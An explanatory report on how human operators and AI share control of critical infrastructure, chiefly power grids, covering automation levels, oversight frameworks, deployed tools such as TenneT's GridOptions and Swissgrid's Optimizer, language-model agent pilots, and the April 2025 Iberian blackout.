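# Human Oversight and Shared Control of Critical Infrastructure Run with AI

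## What does it mean for AI and people to share control of essential systems?

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety or the economy, such as electricity, water, transport and communications. Operators, the trained people in control rooms, monitor these systems and are responsible for acting on them. Their commands travel through operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that monitor and move physical equipment such as pumps, valves, circuit breakers and railway points. A bad command in OT may burn out a transformer or put two trains on one track, whereas one in an office system may corrupt a file that a technician can restore from a backup.

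People and artificial intelligence (AI) share control of a system when both contribute to decisions or actions on it. The AI's part may be small, such as displaying a wind forecast, or large, such as turning equipment on and off while a person watches. Operators have long worked with automation, but AI extends it to forecasts, recommendations and decisions that used to need a person's judgement.

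*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) compares electricity grids, railways and air traffic. It finds that the decisions are much alike in all three, with conflicting goals and little time, though the consequences of a mistake differ. The grid shows most clearly how shared control works, because its physics leaves so little margin for error.

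### A night in the control room

Swissgrid, Switzerland's transmission system operator (TSO), runs the country's high-voltage grid. *Electricity never stops flowing* (Ferraro, 2025), written by a member of its office staff, describes four hours of a night shift there, with three specialists on duty. One monitored the whole grid and could order redispatch, which means changing power plants' output so that no line overloads. Another kept generation and consumption in balance from second to second, comparing offers of extra or reduced power on a European trading platform. The third handled switching. Requests to repair a line reach this desk four weeks ahead, and the team writes a switching order. The engineers on the pylons then trust the control room that the line is dead.

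Each specialist works 378 night hours a year, according to Swissgrid (2025), and passes unfinished problems to the next shift. Most nights are quiet, as this one was. Thomas Marti, one of the specialists, had never faced a critical grid situation in his long career, meaning one in which every measure available in Switzerland and abroad has run out. Marti told Ferraro that twenty years ago the control room needed redispatch, a smaller intervention, about once a year. It now needs it several times a day, mainly because solar and wind output fluctuates.

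American control rooms work similarly. *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic et al., 2024) describes thousands of measurements arriving every few seconds, even at a small or mid-sized grid company. Most control actions still go through people, who talk to field crews and other control centres and repeat instructions back to avoid mistakes. The report's account of how operators think is important for anyone designing an AI adviser. Experienced operators usually recognise a pattern from earlier events, think of one action, and test it mentally and on a simulator. They look for another only if the first one fails.

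### Control from milliseconds to days

Human operators work alongside some controls that act much faster than they do and others that act much more slowly. The fastest are protection devices. A relay measures the current and voltage on a power line, and when the readings match a fault, such as one caused by lightning, it opens a circuit breaker. This usually takes about a tenth of a second or less, which is too fast for a person to take part.

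Supply and demand on a power grid have to match continuously. When they do not, the grid's frequency drifts from its standard value (50 cycles a second in Europe, 60 in North America). Turbines respond to the drift directly, and then a central program called automatic generation control adjusts the output of selected power plants every few seconds.

Operators' own decisions take minutes. North American rules require them to assess the grid's security every 30 minutes, though Anderson and colleagues note that most companies do it every five, which leaves time to repair the model if the software fails to reach a solution. Operators have 15 minutes to correct the most serious violations, those that could cause instability or cascading failures, and they must cut off customers if nothing else works. In the hours and days before, engineers plan by simulating the next day's flows, moving maintenance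 work and rescheduling power plants so that operators do not start the day with few options.

The slower layers of control keep the system far enough from its limits for the faster ones to work. A relay that disconnects an overloaded line protects that line, but the power shifts to neighbouring lines, which trip too if they were already near their limits. The North American blackout of August 2003 began when three lines touched trees within a short time.

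Engineers also sort OT by its distance from the physical process, using the Purdue model. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber-security agencies, used the model in joint guidance with seven other agencies to show where AI can be used. Level 0 holds the sensors and moving parts, which supply training data. Local controllers at level 1 can run small pre-trained models that spot anomalies or balance loads. Level 2 systems supervise a single process, and models there look for early signs of equipment trouble. At level 3, which covers a whole site, models predict maintenance needs and advise operators. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks, where the agencies place language models, typically working on data that the company has exported from OT. In a power grid, protection is at levels 0 and 1, the operator's screens are at levels 2 and 3, and much of the planning is at higher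 levels.

The kind of software matters as much as its place. Rule-based automation follows instructions written by an engineer, such as opening a valve when the pressure passes a set value. Engineers can read the rule and test it case by case. A learned controller gets its behaviour from data or practice. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a program tries actions in a simulated grid, receives a score for the results, and gradually learns a policy, which maps the state of the grid to an action. Once trained, such a controller can respond very quickly, but nobody wrote down the rule it follows, and it may do badly in conditions that its training did not cover.

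A language-model agent is a general-purpose system that combines a large language model, which handles instructions in ordinary language, with tools such as a database or a grid simulator, and pursues a goal over several steps. It might read an outage request, simulate the outage and draft the switching order. But developers usually build some randomness into a language model's output, so the same question can produce different answers, and the model can make false statements that sound plausible. CISA and ASD's ACSC conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT). An agent that needs several seconds to respond is also too slow for protection, though it may be fast enough for planning next week's maintenance.

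### The N-1 rule and a pair of lines

Much of a grid operator's work is preparing for possible failures. The N-1 rule requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. The rule's legal basis in the EU is *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017). If a failure leaves the grid unable to withstand another, the transmission system operator must start to restore compliance "as soon as reasonably practicable", according to the *European Union Electricity Market Glossary*.

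Suppose two parallel lines run from a windy coast to a city, and each can carry 100 megawatts (MW). One carries 70 MW and the other 60 MW. Neither line is overloaded. But if either one fails, the other has to carry everything:

70 MW + 60 MW = 130 MW, on a line with a limit of 100 MW.

The surviving line would run 30% above its limit, heat up and sag towards the ground. It might then trip too, leaving the city with neither line. So the grid already breaks the N-1 rule, although nothing has failed and every reading looks normal. Grid companies call this congestion, and they use the same word when a line is already loaded beyond its limit. The operator has to reduce the combined flow by 30 MW, to 100 MW, or find another route for the power.

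On a real grid, part of a failed line's power would shift to other lines. In an example from Anderson and colleagues, two lines each run at about 70% of their limit. If one fails, the operator's mental arithmetic puts the other at 140%, an overload of 40%, while the simulation gives an overload of 34.8%. Contingency analysis software repeats this calculation for every credible failure, which can mean more than 9,000 cases per run for a territory as large as the western American grid.

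Steps that relieve congestion go by the name of remedial actions, and operators try the free ones first. For the two lines they could:

- bring a third line back early from maintenance, or reconnect the lines inside a substation so that some of the power goes around the pair;
- pay for redispatch, so that the wind farms on the coast produce 30 MW less and a plant near the city produces 30 MW more;
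- reschedule an exchange of power with a neighbouring grid;
- cut off 30 MW of the city's demand, as a last resort.

Operators do sometimes cut customers' power as a last resort. In June 2022, a storm in Ohio knocked out more than 40 power lines during a heatwave, and operators called for a 500 MW cut to prevent a cascade of failures. Even free remedies such as switching changes need care, because a change that helps one pair of lines can overload a third line elsewhere. Operators therefore test a remedy against other possible failures, and in North America they submit it to a regional coordinator for approval.

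### Levels of automation

The work on those two power lines has four parts: reading the flows (sensing), working out what a failure would do (analysing), choosing a remedy (deciding) and sending the commands (acting). Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, proposed that designers choose the degree of automation for each part separately. Grid control rooms already automate the parts to different degrees. Sensing and analysing are highly automatic, with software collecting the measurements and recalculating thousands of possible failures by itself, but people still choose most of the remedies and give the orders.

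The idea of a scale is older. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied undersea vehicles that a person controls from a distance, with more or less help from a computer. Their ten levels of automation run from no help at all to a computer that ignores the person. Applied to the 30 MW redispatch, the scale looks like this:

| Level | What the computer does | What happens on the two lines |
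|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The operator works out the redispatch and orders it |
| 2–4 | Offers all the options, a few, or one | The operator picks a remedy from the screen and carries it out |
| 5 | Carries out its proposal if a person approves | The operator approves, and the commands go to the power plants |
| 6 | Carries out its proposal unless a person vetoes it in time | The redispatch starts after, say, two minutes of silence |
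| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | The operator reads that the redispatch has begun |
| 8–9 | Acts, and informs the person only on request or when its program calls for it | The operator may learn of the redispatch later, or never |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | The operator has no part in it |

With a human in the loop, the AI's action takes effect only after a person approves it, and level 5 is the standard case. With a human on the loop, as at levels 6 and 7, the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. If the operator doesn't respond, an action waits at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6, though the difference looks minor on a screen. An operator who is on the phone could therefore hold up a good action at level 5 or let a bad one through at level 6.

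The time available to act limits how people can share control with AI. An operator with fifteen minutes can consider an action before approving it, but when only two seconds are available, people can control the system only through limits they set beforehand. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise utilities to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and warn that with such systems, problems can escalate before operators know about them.

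Oversight is broader than either arrangement. It requires that a person can understand what the AI is doing, notice when it goes wrong, and stop or correct it. An approval button alone provides none of this. People also find reliable automation hard to supervise. In shared control, the person also does part of the work. An operator might choose the remedies for congestion and leave voltage adjustments to software, then take over both when a storm arrives. Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that no single division of tasks suits every system, and that designers have to reconsider it for each use.

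### Why utilities want AI, and why they hesitate

The problems that power grid operators must solve are growing faster than the time they have to solve them. Marot and colleagues (2022) point out in *Perspectives on Future Power System Control Centers for Energy Transition* that engineers designed today's networks to carry steady flows from large fossil-fuel plants to consumers, and that renewable power is creating more uncertainty than that design allowed for. Operators also receive more data than before, and they often have to connect information from several screens and programs themselves before they can make a decision.

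Grid operators can also face more possible remedies than they have time to check. In *Potential and challenges of AI-powered decision support for short-term system operations*, Viebahn, Naglic and colleagues (2022) studied a case from TenneT, the Dutch transmission system operator, in a region where new solar parks were expected to overload the lines. Even with changes allowed at only seven substations, there were about 200 ways to reconfigure one substation, 15,000 ways to reconfigure two and 600,000 ways to reconfigure three. At one second per simulation, checking the single changes takes a little over three minutes, the pairs about four hours, and the triples a week. In simulation, no single change removed all the overloads, but a learned controller found combinations of two or three that did. An operator with only a few minutes, testing one change at a time, would probably have gone straight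 to redispatch or to switching off solar parks, both of which cost money.

A shortage of trained people adds to the pressure, most visibly in air traffic control. Leyli-abadi and colleagues cite a forecast of 2% annual traffic growth. Airspace capacity depends mainly on how many flights controllers can monitor, and new controllers need training and certification before they can help. Software that reduced the work per flight would raise capacity sooner than training new controllers.

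However, it is difficult to find out whether an AI system is good enough. There is no spare national grid to experiment on, and the real one can't be switched off for a test, so developers train and test in simulators. Any difference between the simulator and the real grid can cause errors. Viebahn and colleagues note that good average performance also offers little reassurance, because security depends on rare events with severe consequences, for which data are scarcest. The layout of the grid also keeps changing as lines go in and out of service, which makes training data less relevant. Researchers have proposed AI methods for contingency analysis since the 1970s, but in 2024 Anderson and colleagues knew of few, if any, in use in control rooms. A year later, Leyli-abadi and colleagues cited a working tool for congestion but described the use of AI decision aids in transmission system operators'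 control rooms as still in its infancy.

Operators also have reservations about AI tools. Many in the United States started out on line crews or naval reactors, and they expect a tool to be available and right almost every time. They also have to justify their actions afterwards, which is difficult if they acted on a recommendation that nobody can explain. Anderson and colleagues expect operators to leave a tool unused if it does not fit how they make decisions.

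An AI system that needs an outside connection gives attackers another way in, and people who rely on AI may lose the ability to run the plant by hand when it fails. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that utilities first consider whether an established, simpler technology would do the job.

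## How can control be divided, and which arrangements are in use?

A utility that adopts an AI system must decide who chooses each action and who carries it out. The AI may only advise, leaving a person to decide and act. It may reach a decision together with the person, or it may act by itself while the person supervises. At least one grid company uses AI as an adviser in its control room, and another lets AI act by itself on one narrow task. Systems in which the AI and a person decide together are still designs and laboratory prototypes.

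### Three frameworks

Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe three modes of control in their framework for AI4REALNET, a European research project whose members include the Dutch and French grid companies and the Swiss railways. In *AI-assisted full human control*, software gathers and combines information and may suggest what to do, but the operator carries out every action. In *joint human-AI decision-making*, the person and the AI can each observe, decide and act, so each needs to know what the other is doing. In *full AI-based control*, the AI performs simple functions from start to finish, but the operator still directs the work by combining those functions to complete a task. The operator must also be able to take detailed control if something fails.

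The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses a similar scale. Its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) distinguishes assistance to humans (level 1), human-AI teaming (level 2) and advanced automation (level 3). Teaming includes cooperation, in which the AI does an assigned part of a person's task, and collaboration, in which the two share a goal and can revise the plan as they go. At level 3 the AI decides and acts, with or without a person supervising. Grid researchers have borrowed these terms. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) classifies TenneT's congestion tool as assistance and mentions teaming as a possible next step.

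Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, start from the person's role instead. They propose four oversight modes for critical infrastructure and match each to a kind of work:

| Oversight mode | The person's role | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Human out of the loop | None in routine operation; the system runs within preset safety limits | Balancing loads within milliseconds, stopping a cascade of electrical failures |
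| Human on the loop | Watches, and can interrupt or take over | Predictive maintenance, steady operation |
| Human in the loop | Approves each high-impact action | Restoring service, reconfiguring a network |
| Human in command | Sets goals, limits and rules for escalation | Crises, large-scale failures, cyber-attacks |

The frameworks match only roughly. Plain assistance has no equivalent among the four oversight modes, because an assisted operator performs the action, whereas a human in the loop approves an action that the system then performs. Teaming is closest to human in the loop. Human on the loop and human out of the loop are both forms of advanced automation in EASA's terms. Human in command concerns who sets the limits rather than how autonomous the system is, so a company can combine it with any of the other modes.

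The division of control in the table depends mainly on how fast an action has to be and how much harm a mistake would do. A blackout calls for both automated and human control, because the first seconds are too short for people to act and later choices, such as which district gets power back first, are too serious to leave to software. Sharma and Pursiainen accept that a system may have to switch between modes or run several at once. Their proposal is conceptual, and they report no trial of it.

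### Assistance: TenneT's GridOptions

TenneT's control room in the Netherlands uses an AI tool called GridOptions, which Viebahn, Kop and colleagues describe in *GridOptions Tool*. Each evening, operators check whether the next day's forecast flows would overload any part of the grid, including after a single failure. The tool's first version has a deliberately narrow scope. It looks for ways to relieve congestion by switching connections at nine substations in a 110-kilovolt region, where new solar parks have changed the flows, and does not consider redispatch.

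The switching works by opening a busbar coupler, a switch that joins two halves of a substation. Once it is open, the halves act as separate junctions and power takes different routes through the surrounding lines. GridOptions narrows down the many possible combinations in four steps:

1. It calculates the flows for every permitted arrangement of the substations at each time step of the next day, both with all equipment in service and after each single failure. At most three couplers may be open at once. A simplified calculation, which ignores voltage, makes this fast enough.
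2. It discards arrangements that break a limit and keeps those that stay within limits for the longest. Then it adds more for the hours that have the fewest left.
3. It joins arrangements into plans for the whole day. Each plan has a cost, which is a weighted sum of five things: line loading with everything in service, line loading after a failure, how often the arrangement changes, how many couplers are open, and how much switching each change takes. A shortest-path algorithm, like those in route planners, finds the cheapest plans. The program repeats this with many random sets of weights.
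4. It groups plans that use the same substations and picks the best from each group on each goal. This leaves 20 to 30 plans, which it recalculates with the full simulator that operators already use.

The changing weights are what make the plans varied. Suppose three plans are available, and the cost is the highest line loading (in per cent) plus a weight times the number of switching changes:

| Plan | Highest loading | Changes | Cost, weight 1 | Cost, weight 3 | Cost, weight 6 |
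|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 0 | 98 | 98 | **98** |
| B | 88% | 2 | 90 | **94** | 100 |
| C | 84% | 4 | **88** | 96 | 108 |

Each plan scores best under one of the weights. A program with a single fixed weight would have shown the operator only one of the three plans, but an operator with a busy night ahead may reasonably prefer the plan with less switching. None of the four steps uses a trained model, so engineers can follow the whole calculation.

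The operator sees a table that lists each plan's highest loading, number of substations to switch and number of open couplers through the day. Colours mark values above a warning threshold. The operator can see in one place, for example, that a plan removes an overload at noon but requires changes at three substations. The operator can then open the detailed loadings for any hour and a drawing of the switches. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues call this evaluative AI, which is software that presents evidence for and against several options rather than a single recommendation that a person can only accept or reject. They expect it to reduce both excessive and insufficient reliance on the tool.

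According to Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, fairly simple plans can often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10–20%. That is useful, but it would not be enough by itself to remove the 30% overload that one failure caused in the earlier example of two lines. The researchers left a systematic analysis of many congested days to a separate article.

In the first deployment, the tool tests a fixed shortlist of plans against the next day's forecast each evening instead of running a new search. The full search can take too long, and a new set of unfamiliar plans every day would be too much for operators to absorb, since they have to understand a plan before using it on a real grid. To make the shortlist, the developers ran the search offline on past days, discussed the results with operators and agreed on which plans to include. The list is to be revised perhaps once a month.

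### What the operators made of it

Viebahn and colleagues studied GridOptions with all eight senior operators who use it, meeting each one separately in the control room. Each operator filled in a questionnaire about trust and worked through 11 small tasks with the tool. Nobody failed a task, and four operators needed no help. Two asked a question about the substation drawings at the end, and two needed help more often. Task success averaged 90 out of 100. The trust score was 69, which the researchers call moderate. The operators had little familiarity with AI tools, and the researchers describe them as rather conservative.

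The workload and usability scores come from only three of the eight participants. The researchers chose two who had done very well on the tasks and one who had done less well, to see whether performance affected the ratings. The three rated usability at 92 out of 100 and workload at zero. The workload score probably reflects a calm session with a few set tasks, and it might be much higher on a busy evening with two lines out of service.

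High task success means that operators can navigate the tool. The study did not measure whether they choose better remedies with it than without it. It also included no cases in which the AI gave poor advice, so it provides no evidence that operators would notice. The five researchers, two of them from TenneT, list this as a gap and also leave open whether using the tool builds trust over time.

Tools like GridOptions remain rare. Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) interviewed six software suppliers and nine grid companies in Europe, the United States, Asia and Australia for *Network Topology Optimisation* (2025), and found no complete tool that handled overloads, voltage and stability together. NESO's engineers still look for switching remedies entirely by hand. NESO estimated that combining two or three switching actions could save it about £75 million a year, but the programme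 it outlined for building such a tool would take ten years.

### Joint work: designs and prototypes

GridOptions passes information only from the tool to the operator. An operator who knows that a crew is working at one substation can't ask the tool for a new plan that leaves that substation alone. Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest letting operators enter their own remedies and compare them with the tool's, and alerting operators when the tool recommends something they haven't seen before. But they want the present version to be shown to be reliable before it takes on a larger role.

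Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, worked out what a two-way version might look like. They asked TenneT operators to think aloud during two sessions in the control room, and found that the right kind of exchange depends on the time left. Forecasts become more certain as an event approaches, but there is less time to use them. They therefore designed a different pattern for each stage:

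| Stage | Uncertainty | The operator | The AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day ahead | High, because forecasts diverge | Picks the forecasts worth preparing for | Finds plans for each forecast and tests them against the others | Several plans, with no commitment yet |
| Same day | Medium | Keeps the part of a plan that works and asks for options for the rest | Recalculates, then warns if conditions outgrow the plan | A series of steps to take as needed |
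| Real time | Low, because the problem has already occurred | Limits the search to one region and a few minutes | Optimises quickly within those limits | One plan to carry out |

In the real-time pattern, equipment fails without warning and the AI flags the violation. The operator reviews the plans prepared for that failure, then wants to know whether the grid would survive another loss. They request a calculation that covers one region and takes less than five minutes, compare the results and choose. As with GridOptions, the operator makes every decision and gives every order, but here they can also steer the search using knowledge the software lacks.

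This exchange takes effort because each round produces another set of results. The researchers say that keeping track of them is one of the main problems for the screen design. Their study is a proposal, and its interface would build on that of GridOptions.

*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot and colleagues, 2022) divides the work differently. As Leyli-abadi and colleagues summarise it, the grid assistant alerts the operator in advance when its confidence in an action is low, which keeps the operator involved. This is also a research proposal. It would let operators concentrate on the doubtful cases, but only if the assistant's confidence falls before it makes a mistake, since otherwise it raises no alarm. Too many alarms would leave the operator with as much work as before.

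A prototype for nuclear plants, NuHF-Claw, estimates the operator's workload and chance of making a mistake, and limits the AI accordingly. In digital control rooms, operators reach valves and readings through layers of screens, and one step of a written procedure may need many clicks. Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *NuHF-Claw*, found one stretch of screen navigation with 11 interactions in a row, enough for an operator to lose their place. Their system has four modules:

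- A procedure module matches the written emergency procedure to the actual buttons and menus, which keeps the language model to steps that exist.
- A "cognitive twin" simulates how a person would see, remember and click, and estimates how long the job will take.
- A risk module uses a language model to estimate the chance of a mistake under the current conditions.
- A safety gate combines these estimates and sets how much the AI may do.

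The time estimate becomes a probability of failure. The researchers assume that the time an operator needs follows a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 0.28. Suppose the median time for a job is 10 minutes and the plant allows 15. The chance of running out of time is then

P(T > 15) = 1 − Φ(ln(15/10) / 0.28) = 1 − Φ(1.45) ≈ 7%,

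where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the plant allows 20 minutes, the chance falls below 1%.

When the combined risk is low, the gate may let the AI help with moving between screens. When the risk is high, or the operator seems overloaded, the AI can only make suggestions, with an explanation, and a person has to approve them. This protects the operator's authority, but it requires more of the operator's attention when the system estimates that the operator has the least to spare. The risk module can also take up to 150 seconds, a long time in an emergency.

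Xiao and colleagues tested NuHF-Claw, a laboratory prototype, on a reactor simulator during a shutdown. One part of the paper describes three graduate students as participants, while another mentions six participants. The predicted times agreed closely with recordings of the participants' cursors, and the predicted workload agreed with their questionnaires. The gate, the system's most important safety feature, is still untested, and the paper gives no results for it, such as how often it stopped a bad suggestion.

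### Supervised autonomy: Swissgrid's Optimizer

Swissgrid has given AI control of one control-room task, the activation of balancing energy, which is the extra or reduced output that keeps generation and consumption balanced. The task involves predicting the size of the imbalance and choosing the cheapest suitable offers in time. On busy days, operators often didn't have time to analyse all the data they had.

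In *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, Steiner describes how the Optimizer took over this work. Steiner is a communications manager at Swissgrid, so this is the company's own account. The idea came from several Master's theses, and a new internal data platform made a product possible. The first version only gave advice. Operators who had activated balancing energy for decades asked why a machine should suddenly do it better. They hardly used the Optimizer, partly because it took so much time. Swissgrid then brought in interns to help in the control centre, which raised usage.

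At a joint meeting, the teams decided to try a more ambitious version, and between January and May 2025 they turned the adviser into an "autopilot" and put it into operation. The Optimizer now forecasts the need, selects the most economical offers and activates them without waiting for approval. Operators regularly check the results and monitor the grid as a whole. This is around level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts and then informs the person.

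Leyli-abadi and colleagues advise introducing AI in small steps, so that people come to trust a tool as an adviser before giving it more authority. Swissgrid's tool, however, was little used while it only gave advice. One of the main obstacles was having to stop and consult it, which automation made unnecessary. Google's data-centre cooling system also moved from advising to acting.

Balancing is probably easier to hand over than substation switching. It recurs all day, its results are visible within minutes, and a poor choice often costs money without endangering equipment, because other automatic controls correct small imbalances. An arrangement that works for balancing may not work for a rare decision with severe consequences.

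According to Swissgrid, automatic activation is daily practice, although Steiner also calls the Optimizer's successful use a "pilot application". Steiner gives no figures for savings, forecast errors or how often operators have stepped in, and does not explain how they would override the Optimizer. Swissgrid plans to extend the Optimizer to other parts of the balancing process.

### What the Genesis Mission funds

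The Genesis Mission is a US government programme that aims to double the country's scientific productivity with AI. In July 2026 the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) listed 278 projects, with a warning that selection did not guarantee funding. By October the first-year total had reached 297, according to *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Most of the projects do not involve grids, and those that do mainly concern planning and advice.

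GRID-OPS-AI is the closest to use in a control room. Oklahoma State University leads the project, and its partners include Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and a local electricity cooperative (Oklahoma State University, 2026). The system would learn from a utility's own data and recommend how to reconfigure the network, use its resources or restore power after an outage. It would consider several possible futures, while many current decisions rely on a single forecast. It would also explain each recommendation in plain language. The lead researcher describes it as "decision support, not autopilot". The team intends to build it into software that the cooperative already uses and compare it with current practice on cost, speed, reliability and resilience. The GridOptions user study did not collect this kind of evidence.

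Among the grid awards covered here that have published figures, the largest is for planning. Brookhaven Lab leads a three-year, $14.2 million project on GridFM, a foundation model for grids, meaning a large model that developers train once and then adapt to many tasks. Its main purpose is to help plan grid expansion by simulating what happens when new loads connect. The team aims to simulate a billion scenarios in 24 hours, or about 11,600 a second. Partners include Con Edison, National Grid and New York's system operator. If the model is accurate enough, the same speed could one day help control-room operators check remedies.

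Other awards are at an earlier stage and fund research projects, none of which is yet a tool in daily use. ASU News' *ASU awarded DOE Genesis Mission grant for electrical grid reliability research* (2026) describes a scenario-planning tool for grid resilience. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) leads a project on decisions in power system planning and operation, and also lists work on measuring uncertainty in both. According to PNNL (2026), the first phase is meant to identify promising approaches and test whether they speed up research.

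### Plans for language-model agents

Grid companies are giving their most general AI systems the least authority. The language-model agents now being tested or planned prepare studies, check documents and give advice, while people keep the authority to switch equipment.

California's grid operator, CAISO, has a pilot that uses AI to help operators process outage requests, in which companies ask permission to take lines and power plants out of service for maintenance. Operators must check each request against the state of the grid and a large set of procedures. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes Genie, a system of language models and agents that collects the relevant information and makes recommendations to the operators. Genie runs in the data centres of its supplier, OATI, whose other software CAISO already used. Enlit World reports that the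 pilot is meant to evaluate how well Genie analyses varied data and operating procedures. CAISO hopes the system will free operators' time for other work.

Argonne National Laboratory has developed GridMind, a language-model "co-pilot" that lets operators use one assistant instead of several disconnected tools. It supports a group of laboratories building AI models for the Genesis Mission. Argonne reports promising test results, but GridMind is still a research system.

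France's grid company, RTE, has published the most detailed plan of the three. Its analysts study questions such as whether the grid could withstand a set of outages, and they repeat the same steps for many different assumptions. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) proposes that AI agents do much of that repetition. An analyst states the question in ordinary language. A planning agent breaks it into steps and shows the plan to the analyst, who approves or changes it. Other agents then run the simulator, summarise the results and get the analyst's approval before starting a new round.

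RTE has built the first part, an open-source connection that gives agents 34 tools for loading, changing and simulating a grid model. Full results can be too large for a language model to process at once, so the software filters and condenses them and keeps the details available on request. It can also save a study as an ordinary program that another engineer can read and rerun. The plan would tie access to a user's job, so staff who operate the grid could not use the planners' tools for modifying the network's structure.

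In preliminary tests, an agent completed a multi-step N-1 analysis on standard test grids and on models as large as RTE's real network. Picault and Goubet have not yet measured how often it succeeds. Before RTE uses the system in operations, they want agents that can recover from errors during long studies, summaries that a reader can trace to the underlying numbers, and a record of every step. A person would still have to explicitly approve critical actions.

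## What makes an operating decision open-ended?

An operating decision is open-ended when nobody has fixed the options, the goals or the relevant facts in advance. Swissgrid's Optimizer makes decisions that are not open-ended, because it selects from a list of offers to get the lowest cost, and an engineer can check afterwards whether it chose well. An operator facing an event that no procedure covers has no such list, and may not know what has failed or which remedies would work. The operator may also have to choose between sparing a transformer and keeping a town supplied, and experienced operators could reasonably disagree about that choice.

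The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983), distinguished three ways in which operators work:

- Skill-based behaviour is practised and needs little conscious thought, such as scanning familiar screens for a wrong value.
- Rule-based behaviour means recognising a situation and applying a known response, such as opening a particular busbar coupler when a particular line overloads.
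- Knowledge-based behaviour begins when no known rule fits. The operator has to reason from an understanding of how the system works, form a goal and compare possible plans.

These categories describe the operator's thinking rather than the task. An overload that a veteran handles by rule may require a trainee to reason from physics. Operators can also misjudge which kind of thinking a situation needs and apply a familiar rule to a new problem that only resembles one they know.

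Open-ended decisions mostly call for knowledge-based behaviour, which is hard to test as a whole. It has parts, however, that a utility could test separately in a simulator, with people or with AI:

| Part of the decision | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Recognising that the situation is new | Mix familiar events with subtly altered ones, and count missed changes and false alarms |
| Working out what is happening from partial data | Withhold some measurements, then ask for the likely causes and how certain each one is |
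| Inventing options | Remove the standard remedy and simulate whatever the person or AI proposes instead |
| Weighing goals that conflict | Set cost against security of supply, and ask for the reasons behind each choice |
| Deciding when to stop and ask | Include cases that nobody could solve with the data given, and count both rash actions and needless questions |

An operator who takes time to ask for help or more data may lose options. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "last time to decide" for the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If a line will trip at 14:20 and a power plant needs 15 minutes to change its output, the operator must order the change by 14:05. After that, redispatch from that plant is no longer an option.

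### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid companies and regulators. Its *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes the blackout as Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage. The panel found several interacting causes and no single root cause.

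The account closest to the control room is Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025). Red Eléctrica runs Spain's high-voltage grid, so it had an interest in how people judged its decisions. It blames power plants for much of what went wrong.

The trouble began with oscillations, in which groups of generators swing against each other and the power on the lines between them rises and falls. The damping ratio measures how quickly the swings die away. At a ratio of 20%, each swing is about 72% smaller than the one before; at 5%, it is 27% smaller; and at zero, the swings continue indefinitely. At noon, the damping ratio of the slow oscillation between Iberia and the rest of Europe was 20%, and Red Eléctrica saw nothing unusual.

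| Time | What the operators saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | Power swinging 0.6 times a second, with voltages as low as 375 kilovolts (kV) on the 400 kV grid | Connected extra lines, cut exports to France by 800 MW, put the direct-current link to France on constant power, and disconnected shunt reactors to raise the voltage |
| 12:16 | The same swing again, with low voltages | Disconnected more reactors |
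| 12:19–12:22 | A slower swing, 0.2 times a second, across Europe | Connected more lines and cut exports to France and Portugal |
| 12:22–12:32 | Voltages rising but within limits, and a warning that a nuclear plant might trip | Began reconnecting reactors and asked gas plants to prepare to start |
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | A rapid rise in voltage | Had too little time to connect the remaining reactors by hand |
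| 12:32:57–12:33:24 | Power plants disconnecting one after another | Could not intervene before the collapse |

### How the remedies raised the voltage

Voltage depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between electric and magnetic fields without doing useful work. Equipment raises the voltage when it produces reactive power and lowers it when it absorbs reactive power. A shunt reactor is a large coil that absorbs reactive power. A power line produces a nearly constant amount as long as it is connected, but also absorbs an amount that grows with the square of the current.

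Suppose a busy line absorbs 100 units of reactive power and produces 60, so it absorbs a net 40. If the operator halves the current, the line absorbs only a quarter as much, or 25 units, but still produces 60. It now produces a net 35 units, which raises the voltage. Cutting exports had this effect on lines across Spain. Connecting extra lines added more reactive power and reduced the current on each line.

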